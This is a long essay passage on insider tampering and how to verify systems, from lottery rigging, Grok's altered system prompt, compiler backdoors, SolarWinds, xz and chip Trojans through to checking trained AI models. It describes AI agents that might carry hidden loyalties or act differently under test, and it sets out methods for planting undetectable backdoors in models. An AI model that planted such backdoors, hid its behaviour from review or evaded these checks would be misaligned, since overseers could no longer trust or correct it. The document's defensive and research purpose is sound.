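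The association had outsiders verify its code, but the file that investigators found on Wisconsin's machines wasn't the one it had submitted. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* reports that the extra code was added after a lottery security firm had approved the generator. Robert Rhodes, a friend who claimed one of the prizes, told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the program in front of a camera while an outside auditor watched online, and slipping in a file with exactly the same size and checksum (a fingerprint similar to a hash) as the legitimate one. Rhodes's account is second-hand, and Forgrave says only that the extra code was too small to change the file's size much.

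Tipton's colleagues probably missed nothing in the draw room, because he had rigged the lottery software earlier, but the case can look like a failure of the two-person rule as well. At his trial in 2015, prosecutors argued that he had entered the association's draw room on 20 November 2010, supposedly to change the clocks, and had plugged in a USB stick carrying a rootkit, a program that takes over a computer while hiding itself. Two colleagues were with him. A news report carried by Iowa State University says that one camera recorded only one second per minute that day, and that the association had no means of checking its machines for rootkits. After the jury convicted Tipton, examiners found his code in the lottery software itself, and Forgrave writes that the rootkit theory was wrong.

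None of the association's security controls exposed Tipton. The Iowa Lottery became suspicious in 2011 because the people presenting a $16.5 million ticket wouldn't identify its owner, and one of them described clothes that didn't match the shop's video of the buyer. In October 2014 investigators released the video, and lottery employees in Maine and Iowa recognised his voice. An anonymous caller later told prosecutors that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery, which led them to look for other tickets.

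Tipton had been wiping old machines, according to The Gazette's *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (2017). Wisconsin had kept its retired machines in locked storage, where he couldn't reach them. Examiners used those machines to recreate the conditions of the four suspect draws and got the same winning numbers.

Tipton rigged his first draw in Colorado in November 2005 and was arrested more than nine years later, in January 2015. Lotteries in other states paid out nearly $3 million, and only Iowa withheld a prize. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that the state's Supreme Court overturned Iowa's first conviction of Tipton in 2017 because the investigation was too slow. He had already agreed to plead guilty to another charge, and he received a sentence of up to 25 years.

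Stricter separation of duties would probably have stopped Tipton. If someone else had compiled the approved code and installed it on the machines, he would have needed an accomplice or a trick that got past the outside review. The Gazette reports that lotteries have since tightened their security procedures and separation of duties.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Changing how a chatbot behaves can be much easier than rigging a lottery machine. Companies give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of instructions included at the start of each conversation. An employee who can edit that prompt needs only minutes to change the answers that millions of people receive, without changing the model's weights or training data.

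In February 2025, users who got xAI's chatbot Grok to show its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said publicly that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that the company had removed it once people pointed it out. Evidently, a single employee could change the prompt without anyone else's approval.

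The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process for such changes.

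xAI therefore had a review rule by May, but employees could still skip it. Software can enforce a two-person rule by refusing to load a new prompt until a second person has approved that exact text. If an administrator can switch off this requirement, doing so should also require a second person's approval. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts.

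Members of the public noticed both changes, and both were crude. The February line named two famous people, and the May change made Grok bring up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If someone had instructed the model to slightly favor one political party, users might never have noticed, especially if they couldn't read the prompt. Publishing prompts is therefore a useful safeguard, but only if the published text is what the model receives.

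### Executives who can override the rules

xAI has not said publicly who made the May change. Musk had often spoken about the same subject, which led to speculation, but no public evidence shows whether the person responsible was a junior engineer or someone senior.

The choice of safeguard depends on who might try to bypass it. A junior engineer who bypasses review has broken a rule that managers want to enforce. An executive can ask for an exception, and the employee who is supposed to refuse may fear for their job, in which case only one of the two is really deciding. Under the Air Force's two-person rule, military law backs the second person's duty to intervene, whoever is acting. A software reviewer usually has much less protection.

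A company can make it easier for a second approver to refuse a request by choosing someone who doesn't report to the first. It can send copies of its logs to the board or an outside auditor, so that an executive who orders an exception can't also erase the record of it. It can also deny executives direct access to the weights and prompts, since few of them need it. These measures will not stop a determined owner who can replace the board and dismiss the auditor. Protection then depends on people outside the company who can check the system themselves.

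### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write most of the code at some AI companies, so they need permission to edit files that only employees used to edit. A company can't vet an agent as it vets people, because an agent has no bank account that might reveal a motive and no former employers to call. Developers can test how an agent behaves, but that is product verification, which is difficult because a model might behave differently in tests than in real use.

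The polygraph example also assumes that only a few individuals are dishonest. A thousand agents running on the same weights are closer to a single employee working in a thousand places. If training has given the model a secret loyalty, every copy may have it. Differences in their instructions might make only some copies act on it. Still, even if most of the agents a company has tested were sound, it can't assume that most of its agents are.

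The two-person rule is weaker when both parties are copies of the same model. If one copy writes a change and another reviews it, the review may catch ordinary mistakes, but both copies could share the same hidden flaw. The Air Force bans pairing two people with interim certification for a similar reason, since neither can vouch for the other. A model from a different developer would be a more independent reviewer, though models trained on similar public data might still share some weaknesses. A human reviewer is more independent still, but no human can carefully read everything that a large team of agents writes. The company therefore has to reserve human approval for the files where tampering would do the most damage, such as the training code, the data filters and the access rules.

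Other parts of access control suit agents better than people. A company can give an agent exactly the permissions it needs for one task, remove them an hour later and log every command without causing resentment. But Barlet cites a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. He recommends restricting each agent to the resources it needs, to limit the damage a compromised one can do.

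### How much the failures count against access control

Defenders of access control can fairly say that these cases show what happens when it is weak. Tipton wrote, updated and serviced the same software. In February 2025 an xAI employee could change Grok's prompt without asking anyone, and in May someone could bypass the review. Better separation of duties would probably have prevented all three incidents without any advance in testing or forensic science.

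The record of known cases is also biased, because successful prevention goes unrecorded. If a security director decides against rigging a lottery because a colleague has to install the code, there is no criminal complaint to count. The National Research Council had this problem when it studied spies, since it had the 139 known cases but no count of the people whom screening had deterred.

A weakness of this argument is that successful tampering may also leave no trace. Tipton's known rigged draws ran from 2005 to 2011, and for most of that time the association could have cited its clean record as proof that its controls worked. An owner could see no incidents for a long time with excellent access control, but also with poor access control and a careful insider.

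Owners can get better evidence of whether their controls work by attacking them. A company can ask a trusted engineer to try to install a harmless change without approval, then see whether the system blocks it and how long it takes anyone to notice. If xAI had tried this with Grok's prompt after February, it might have found the way around its review before somebody used it in May.

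## Verifying software and chips

Outside reviewers approved Eddie Tipton's lottery code, but Wisconsin's machines ran a different file. Much of software verification is meant to rule out such a mismatch. A compiler turns a program's source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions. Executables are very hard to read, so reviewers almost always read the source code instead. The owner then needs evidence that the executable came from that source and nothing else.

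The simplest method is to compile the reviewed source in-house and run only the result, but this fails if somebody has tampered with the compiler.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built a compiler like that in the 1970s. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains in three steps how it worked.

The first step is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This is a well-known programming puzzle, and the solution can carry any amount of other text with it.

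The second step relies on programmers often writing a compiler in its own language, so that each version compiles the next. Information can then remain in the executable after it is removed from the source. Thompson's example is the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab. At first, the source must state that "\v" means character number 11. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiler can now translate the symbol. Every later version gets the number from the version before it, though the source no longer contains it.

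In the third step, Thompson added two pieces of hidden code to the compiler. When the compiler compiled the Unix login program, the first piece inserted a backdoor, a password that would let Thompson log in as any user. When it compiled its own source, the second piece inserted both pieces again, using the self-copying trick. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, anyone who used the installed compiler to compile the clean compiler source got another tampered compiler, which would put the backdoor into the login program even when that program's source was clean.

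Thompson concluded that no amount of reading its source code can make untrusted software safe to use. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which is an argument for vetting developers over checking their code.

The attack takes little code. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) describes how the programmer Russ Cox got the original code from Thompson that year and ran it. Thompson's code had 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had once induced another group at Bell Labs to copy the tampered compiler, and the group noticed that a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. By Thompson's account, they broke the backdoor without working out what it was. In Cox's run, the clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the tampered one 12,918, so anybody who knew the right size could have detected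 the tampering. Two extra kilobytes would be much harder to notice in a modern compiler.

### David Wheeler's answer

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a practical test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It requires a second compiler from a different source. Suppose an owner wants to check compiler A and has both its source code and the official executable. In the simplest case, where A's developers used A to compile itself, the test goes like this:

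1. Compile A's source with the second compiler. The result won't match the official executable, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
2. Use that result to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the new executable with the official one, bit by bit.

Two differently built copies of compiler A should produce identical output from the same source. Similarly, two C compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different executables, but both executables should print 4. If the official executable of compiler A contains Thompson's hidden code, the copy built starting with the second compiler won't contain it, and the two outputs will differ.

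The test assumes that the second compiler, the computer and the comparison program are free of hidden code that would affect this particular test. It also assumes that the second compiler interprets A's source in the same way, and that A always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler recommends first repeating the official build exactly, but found that this often fails because organisations haven't recorded enough about how they made the original.

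The second compiler can be slow, lack most features or even contain malicious code, as long as the test never triggers that code. An owner could also keep the compiler secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for.

Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate backdoor and GCC, which is large and widely used. Thompson was therefore too pessimistic. An attacker now has to tamper with both compilers, and owners can run the test again with a third. However, the test only shows that the executable matches the source. If the backdoor is in the source, both compilers will reproduce it, so someone still has to read the source.

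The developers of the Go programming language avoid the problem in another way. Each version of their compiler can be built from an earlier release, back to version 1.4, which they wrote in C. Anyone can repeat the chain, and no compiler in it has to build itself, though the C compiler used to build version 1.4 still needs to be sound.

### Rebuilding software to see if it matches

Few owners write compilers, but they can apply the same kind of comparison to any program. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies. A university, a company and a volunteer could each compile a program and compare its hash with that of the official release. If all the hashes match, an attacker would have had to tamper with every build in the same way to go undetected.

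Most mismatches are harmless. Many programs store the time or folder in which they were compiled, so two untampered builds can differ. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) attributes about 15% of failures in Nix, a large collection of software packages, to embedded dates. But as Levsen notes, there might be backdoors among the harmless differences, so developers have to remove the harmless causes before a mismatch is good evidence of tampering.

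Debian, a free operating system that runs on many servers, has come closest to making a large collection of software reproducible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that 95.2% of Debian's packages were reproducible in November 2023, compared with 75.8% for Arch Linux, and that no large Linux distribution required packages to be reproducible. In May 2026 Debian began to block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026), though the team can still grant exceptions.

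Other software is far behind. Reproducible Builds (2026), a monthly report from a project that promotes the practice, describes two recent studies. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild old Android apps from the F-Droid app store, all of which had matched when the store published them.

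| Software | Share that matched bit for bit |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PCs and servers (May 2026) | 97.2% |
| Debian's current stable release, same machines (May 2026) | 95.6% |
| Nix packages (2017–2023) | 69% to 91%, depending on the date |
| F-Droid apps (18,904 versions from 2018–2026) | about 78% |
| Popular Python packages (2026) | 15.4% with one rebuilding tool, 19.1% with another |

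The F-Droid figure combines two rates. Only 83% of the apps still compiled, and 94% of those matched. Apps that failed to compile usually did so because a component they needed had disappeared. An owner who may want to investigate a program years later therefore has to archive its components and build tools as well as its source.

Only 82.7% of the security updates for Debian's stable release matched, which is below Debian's average, although that figure covers few packages, with 15 failures. Owners tend to install security updates quickly, so these packages would be useful targets for an attacker.

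More of the Python rebuilds match if the comparison ignores differences that appear harmless. Dietrich and colleagues used a tool that does this and matched 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had equivalent source. This makes the check much more useful, but the owner has to trust the tool's rules about what is harmless.

### Signatures, build records and proofs

Most owners rely on a much simpler check, the digital signature. A developer signs a program with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the keyholder signed that exact file. The check shows whether somebody swapped the file on the way to the customer, but not what the file contained when the developer signed it.

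Signed provenance adds a record of how a program was built. The build system lists the source version, the tools, the instructions and the hash of the result, and signs the list. An owner can then refuse any program whose record doesn't show that it was built from reviewed source. If Wisconsin had required such records, and Tipton had been unable to sign them, his file would have failed the check. An intruder who controls the build system can make it sign a false record, so the record is more reliable when independent builders have used it to reproduce the program.

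Formal verification, the most ambitious check, is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For example, a proof that a lottery program always takes its seed from the Geiger counter would cover every date, including the few on which Tipton rigged the draw. Wheeler describes CompCert, which compiles a large part of the C language and has a computer-checked proof that its output means the same as the source. Such a compiler may lack useful optimisations because these are hard to prove correct, but it could serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test.

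A proof can't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down. It also applies only to the code that was verified, so it would not have covered the different file on Wisconsin's machines.

### SolarWinds and xz

Two attacks show how differently these checks perform. SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software helps large organisations, including much of the federal government, manage their networks. Hackers probably got into the company's systems in September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An Orion update the next month contained their harmless test code, and by February 2020 they were inserting a backdoor.

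CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program the hackers used. It ran on a build server, waited for Orion to start compiling, and replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor. It restored the original file afterward. The hackers also made sure the swap would not break the build, since a failure might have alerted the developers. Krebs on Security (2021) recounts that SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it to customers as a normal update. Thousands of customers installed it, though SecurityWeek reports that the hackers sent further malware to only a few hundred. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

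The attacker who compromised xz, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, gained access gradually by contributing to the project. One volunteer had maintained xz for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan started to contribute useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed for extra help. By 2023 Jia Tan could change the code and publish releases.

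In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. The script that activated it was only in the source package that Jia Tan released, which Linux distributions used for their builds. In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux.

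| Check | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes, because the company signed the altered program | Passes, because an authorised maintainer signed the release |
| Reading the source in the repository | Finds nothing, because the swap happened only during compilation | Unlikely to find it, because the code looked like compressed test data |
| Signed provenance | Fails to help if the infected server writes the record | Shows that the release didn't come straight from the repository, if the project requires a record |
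| Comparing the released source with the repository | Impossible for customers, who received no source | Finds the extra script |
| Rebuilding on an independent machine | Finds the backdoor | Finds nothing, because the same source gives the same backdoor |
| Wheeler's test of the compiler | Finds nothing, because the compiler was sound | Finds nothing, for the same reason |
| Formal verification | Finds nothing in the clean source | Helps only if the proof covers the build scripts and the final program |

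The SolarWinds attack is the best argument for independent rebuilding. The hackers' program inserted a backdoor while the company's software was being compiled, but it could do this only on a machine it was running on. Rebuilding the same source code on a clean machine would have produced a version without the backdoor, and comparing the two versions would have exposed the tampering. For this check, SolarWinds would have needed reproducible builds and either a second build system that the intruders couldn't reach or an outsider to whom it gave its source code.

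For xz, the useful comparison was between the released package and the public history, but a reviewer could easily have dismissed a difference between them because release packages often contain generated files that aren't in the repository. In a study of 2,984 Python packages, summarised by Reproducible Builds, Yan Li and colleagues found that the usual method of matching a release to its history, by version label, failed for about 15% of packages. Checking those by hand would have meant going through more than 10.3 million recorded changes. Their method, which matches the contents of files, reduced this to under 65,000. That makes it more realistic to check releases routinely, though someone would still have to recognise a malicious script.

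The access controls on xz worked as intended, since the original maintainer chose to give Jia Tan access. The only vetting was two years of good work, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A two-person rule might have helped, but the second person would have needed the time and skill to question a file of apparently random test data.

### Comparing chips with their designs

Most chip designers send their design files to another company's factory, and it's hard to tell whether the chips that come back match the design. A factory employee, or someone who intercepts the files, can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that no software update can remove.

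In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether comparing microscope images with design files could reveal such changes. They used four chips, from the 90-nanometre generation to the smaller and newer 28-nanometre one. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one team secretly altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each file had ten changes to its standard cells, the small catalogue blocks that each perform a simple operation and together make up a chip's logic. Four changes made a working cell on the chip look like an unexpected addition, and six made a cell look like a replacement for a different one.

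The other team did not know where the changes were. It removed the back of each chip by grinding and etching, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

| Chip generation | Cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
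| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

These are good results. Only about 1 in 15 of the cells the software flagged was a real change, but an analyst can look at 554 pictures, and many of the false alarms came from dust.

All three misses were replaced cells on the smallest chip. The researchers hoped that better microscopes and software would fix this. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of each cell's vias, the tiny metal connections between layers. This method found all six replaced cells on every chip. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where bright specks in the images looked like vias.

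Better software did not solve the whole problem. The original team had picked its changes at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. Typically, one cell in a pair gives the opposite output of the other. They designed a processor in which swapping two such cells would give every program the highest level of access to the machine. They never manufactured it, but they had pictures of almost all the cells and could tell from these that the swap would not show.

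Designers can defend against this by leaving the nine cell types in those pairs out of their chips, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% in the researchers' test. The factory still has those cells in its catalogue, but an attacker who uses one will be replacing something that looks different.

Some changes to a chip are hard to detect. Factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, and altering the dose can change how a circuit works without changing its visible shape. Special imaging can reveal this, but it would be expensive to do across a whole chip. Electrical tests are cheaper, but they can miss a Trojan (a malicious change to the circuit) that activates only under rare conditions. Comparing the chip with its design won't reveal a Trojan that was already in the design.

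The imaging also destroys the chip, so the owner can inspect only a sample. If an attacker altered the design before production, every chip will have the Trojan, and one good inspection could find it. If someone instead slips tampered chips into a delivery and they make up 1% of it, inspecting five chips gives only about a 5% chance of picking a tampered one.

Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as chips shrink, and the 28-nanometre generation is already old. Designers can also try to leave no room in the layout for attackers to add anything. In an exercise with a 7-nanometre technology, 23 designers in four teams hardened chip layouts against three attackers. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports that even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

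Although their paper is about detection, Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with strict access controls, protected design files and a log of every change, because these reduce the opportunities for tampering before anyone has to inspect a chip. That is sensible advice for buyers such as the US military, which depend on factories they don't own.

### Checking the result instead of the machine

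An owner can sometimes check a machine's results against a separate record instead of inspecting the machine. Voting is the best-developed example. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that election officials prefer systems in which an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Rivest (2008) published this definition of software independence in a journal under the same title.

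A touchscreen voting machine with no paper record fails this test, because the only evidence of how people voted comes from the software itself. A scanner that counts paper ballots can pass even if its software has backdoors, because people can still count the ballots by hand.

Election officials usually don't have to count every ballot to check the scanners' result. Suppose the scanners report that Ana beat Ben by 60% to 40%, and officials want at most a 5% chance of confirming the wrong winner. They start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. A ballot for Ana multiplies the score by 1.2, which is her reported 60% divided by the 50% she would have in a tie. A ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.8, which is 40% divided by 50%. The officials confirm Ana's win if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

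After 150 ballots, 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, so the officials can stop sampling. If Ana had really received 45% of the votes, a typical sample would contain about 68 ballots for her and 82 for Ben. The score would then be about 0.003, and they would give up on sampling and count every ballot by hand.

The 5% limit works because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise the score by 20% or lower it by 20%, so on average it stays the same. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If Ben actually won, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

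Close elections need bigger samples. With a reported result of 52% to 48%, a sample that matched the reported shares would need about 3,700 ballots to reach a score of 20, whether the election was in a town or a large country.

This kind of audit finds honest mistakes as well as tampering, and officials don't need access to the scanner's code. But it moves the need for access control to the paper ballots. Voters have to mark them by hand or check what a machine printed, and guards have to stop anyone from replacing them before the audit. The sample must also be unpredictable, or an attacker could alter only the ballots that nobody will draw.

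Few systems produce results this easy to check. A missile's result, for example, comes too late to reject.

### When verification is strong

All of these checks compare one thing with another, so the owner needs a trustworthy reference, such as reviewed source code, a chip design or a box of ballots. Access control is most worthwhile for the reference, because an attacker who can alter it can make a tampered system pass. The reference is also usually easier to guard than every factory, server and delivery van that handles the finished product.

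Production also has to be repeatable, or at least predictable enough that a difference stands out. A mismatch is worth investigating when 97% of packages match, but when fewer than 20% match, as with Python packages, a backdoor is hard to pick out from the many other differences. Trained AI models are even harder to verify, because two training runs rarely produce identical weights and no readable source specifies what the weights should be.

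The checkers have to be independent of the producer and of each other. Suppose each of three builders has a 5% chance of having an intruder on its machine. If the intrusions are unrelated, the chance that all three machines have an intruder is 1 in 8,000. If the builders rent their machines from the same cloud company, a single intruder there might reach all three, so the second and third builders add much less assurance than they seem to.

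When all three conditions hold, an owner can relax the vetting of people who run the build servers, because tampering at that stage would show up when the other builders compared their results. The people who approve the source still need as much scrutiny as before, because if one of them inserts a backdoor, as Jia Tan did, every independent builder will reproduce it.

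## Verifying trained AI models

Wheeler's test and independent rebuilding both require readable source code and a build that produces the same output every time, and trained AI models have neither. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so an inspector who opens the file won't find a line of code that makes it favour one candidate.

The closest equivalent to source code for a trained model is its training data, together with the training program and its settings. Nobody can read trillions of words of data, and running the same program on the same data usually gives different weights, partly because computers round numbers. When a typical computer adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it gets 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on the order. Training spreads such sums over thousands of chips, which may finish in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow during the run.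 A mismatch between the weights from two runs is therefore not evidence of tampering.

### Signatures and records

Developers can sign the snapshots they save during training, called checkpoints, just as they sign programs. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recommend a signed manifest that lists the model's origins, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. Signing takes little computation even for the largest models, because computing the hash to be signed only requires reading the file once.

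A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering before the company signed the file, as happened with SolarWinds' software. Checking the signature only on delivery also misses later changes, so the owner has to keep checking it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from. A developer can hash every file of data and code before training and give the hashes to an outsider, so that nobody can replace the files unnoticed. This works for a model of any size, though storing all the data costs money. If investigators later discover that somebody poisoned a code repository, they can look up which models were trained on it.

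A record of where training data came from can be accurate even if the data is poisoned. It might correctly list which website a document came from and when, although nobody realised that the document had been planted there. Some poisoned data also gets past filters, even when the filters' designers know what to look for.

### Repeating parts of a training run

A developer may claim that it trained a model by running a particular program on particular data. To check this, an inspector can rerun the training from one saved checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the second checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. Researchers call this approach proof-of-learning.

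Repeating the whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so inspectors would normally repeat a sample. If the run has 1,000 stretches, repeating ten costs about 1% as much. Ten randomly chosen stretches give a 40% chance of catching someone who interfered with 50 of the 1,000, but only a 1% chance of catching someone who altered the weights once. Inspectors can improve their odds by starting with the stretches in which the weights changed most.

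A dishonest developer might also prepare data and code that pass a partial repeat of the training but did not produce the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how rival states could check each other's AI development, lists detecting this as an unsolved problem. In one of its proposals, inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work and also measure the data centre's power use to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Otherwise a developer could declare one training run and hide another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around such technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress.

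The proposal also depends on physical security. The inspectors need a separate group of computers for the repeats, and both sides have to be confident that the other hasn't tampered with it.

Even repeating a training run exactly will not expose poisoned data, because the inspector trains on the same poisoned documents as the developer and gets the same backdoor. Similarly, anyone who rebuilt xz from the released source got the backdoor Jia Tan had put there.

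### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could verify the whole training run rather than a sample of it. The developer commits to the data and program by publishing their hashes, trains the model, and produces a proof that those inputs led to the model's weights. Checking the proof takes far less computing than training the model.

Producing a proof that a model was trained correctly is the expensive part of verification. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it took considerably more work than the training itself. If it took ten times as much, the proof for a training run with a $100 million computing bill would cost another $1 billion.

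A valid proof can also miss a backdoor if it covers only the training program and data. Training begins with random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to plant a backdoor by changing only those. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them together in a way that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Goldwasser and colleagues think proofs suit customers who know exactly what training they want and are only renting the computers. Most buyers of AI models also rely on the developer to choose the data and design the training. A proof that the developer followed its own plan doesn't show these buyers whether the plan was good.

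A proof of faithful training does not show that the training data was clean. If an attacker had slipped the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment into the dataset, the developer would have committed to them along with everything else, and the proof would still be correct. A buyer worried about backdoors therefore also needs to examine the finished model.

### What "undetectable" means

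Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might have planted a backdoor that approves anyone who changes the last few digits of the loan amount in a secret way, and might charge applicants to use it. The bank's tests would almost certainly not include an application changed in this way.

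A 2022 theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test, existing or future, can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" here roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the model gets larger. The theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is the kind of assumption modern cryptography relies on.

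The first version of the theorem applies to an inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker can add a part to any model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature hidden in digits that hardly matter. When the input contains one, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so an inspector has no realistic chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

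An inspector who has the weights might notice the signature check. The second version of the theorem covers this inspector too, who also gets the training data, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model. In one of them, training starts by creating many features of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* is a random shift. The model adds up the features with learned weights and approves the loan if the total is positive.

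The attacker picks a secret change *s* and draws every *g* so that *g*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an application then moves each cosine by half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and of the total, so a rejection becomes an approval. The numbers in *g* look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know *s*. Telling them apart from random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

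This second version is far from applying to a modern chatbot. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model. Other researchers have extended the result to language models using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with many layers and uses a statistical definition of undetectability, a stronger guarantee that holds however much computing power the inspector has.

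The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors. It is much weaker evidence about the backdoors attackers are likely to plant, which may be far easier to detect.

### Who could plant one

Hiding a backdoor cryptographically seems to require more access than most attackers have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison data, by labelling examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers. For the attack to work, the model has to learn that rule from the attacker's examples. A defender with the model and the same number of labelled examples could then learn the rule too by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, such as a signature check, is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning.

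Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret was a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This is only moderately reassuring, because a defender may have no examples of triggered inputs until after an attack, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to get them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule as well as choosing their labels. But the known cryptographic backdoors all require control over the model's weights or the randomness used in training. Some employees control both, which is more than an outsider can do by posting poisoned data on a website. Access control can therefore help most against the backdoors that are hardest to find by inspection.

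### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. More training may not be enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but the owner needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and an attacker who expects the noise can design around it.

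In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a method that provably removes backdoors from some models without needing to detect them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

To illustrate the idea, suppose a program that adds numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and we want *x* + *y*. We pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to *x* + *y* gains nothing, because every calculation we give the program includes a random number. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so we repeat the process with new values of *u* and take the majority answer. After 101 rounds, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time.

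This works because addition has a simple structure that lets us work out one answer from others. The 2024 paper extends the approach to tasks whose correct answers are close to certain well-behaved functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing an essay or a computer program, so owners of language models have to look for the backdoor instead.

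### Microsoft's scanner

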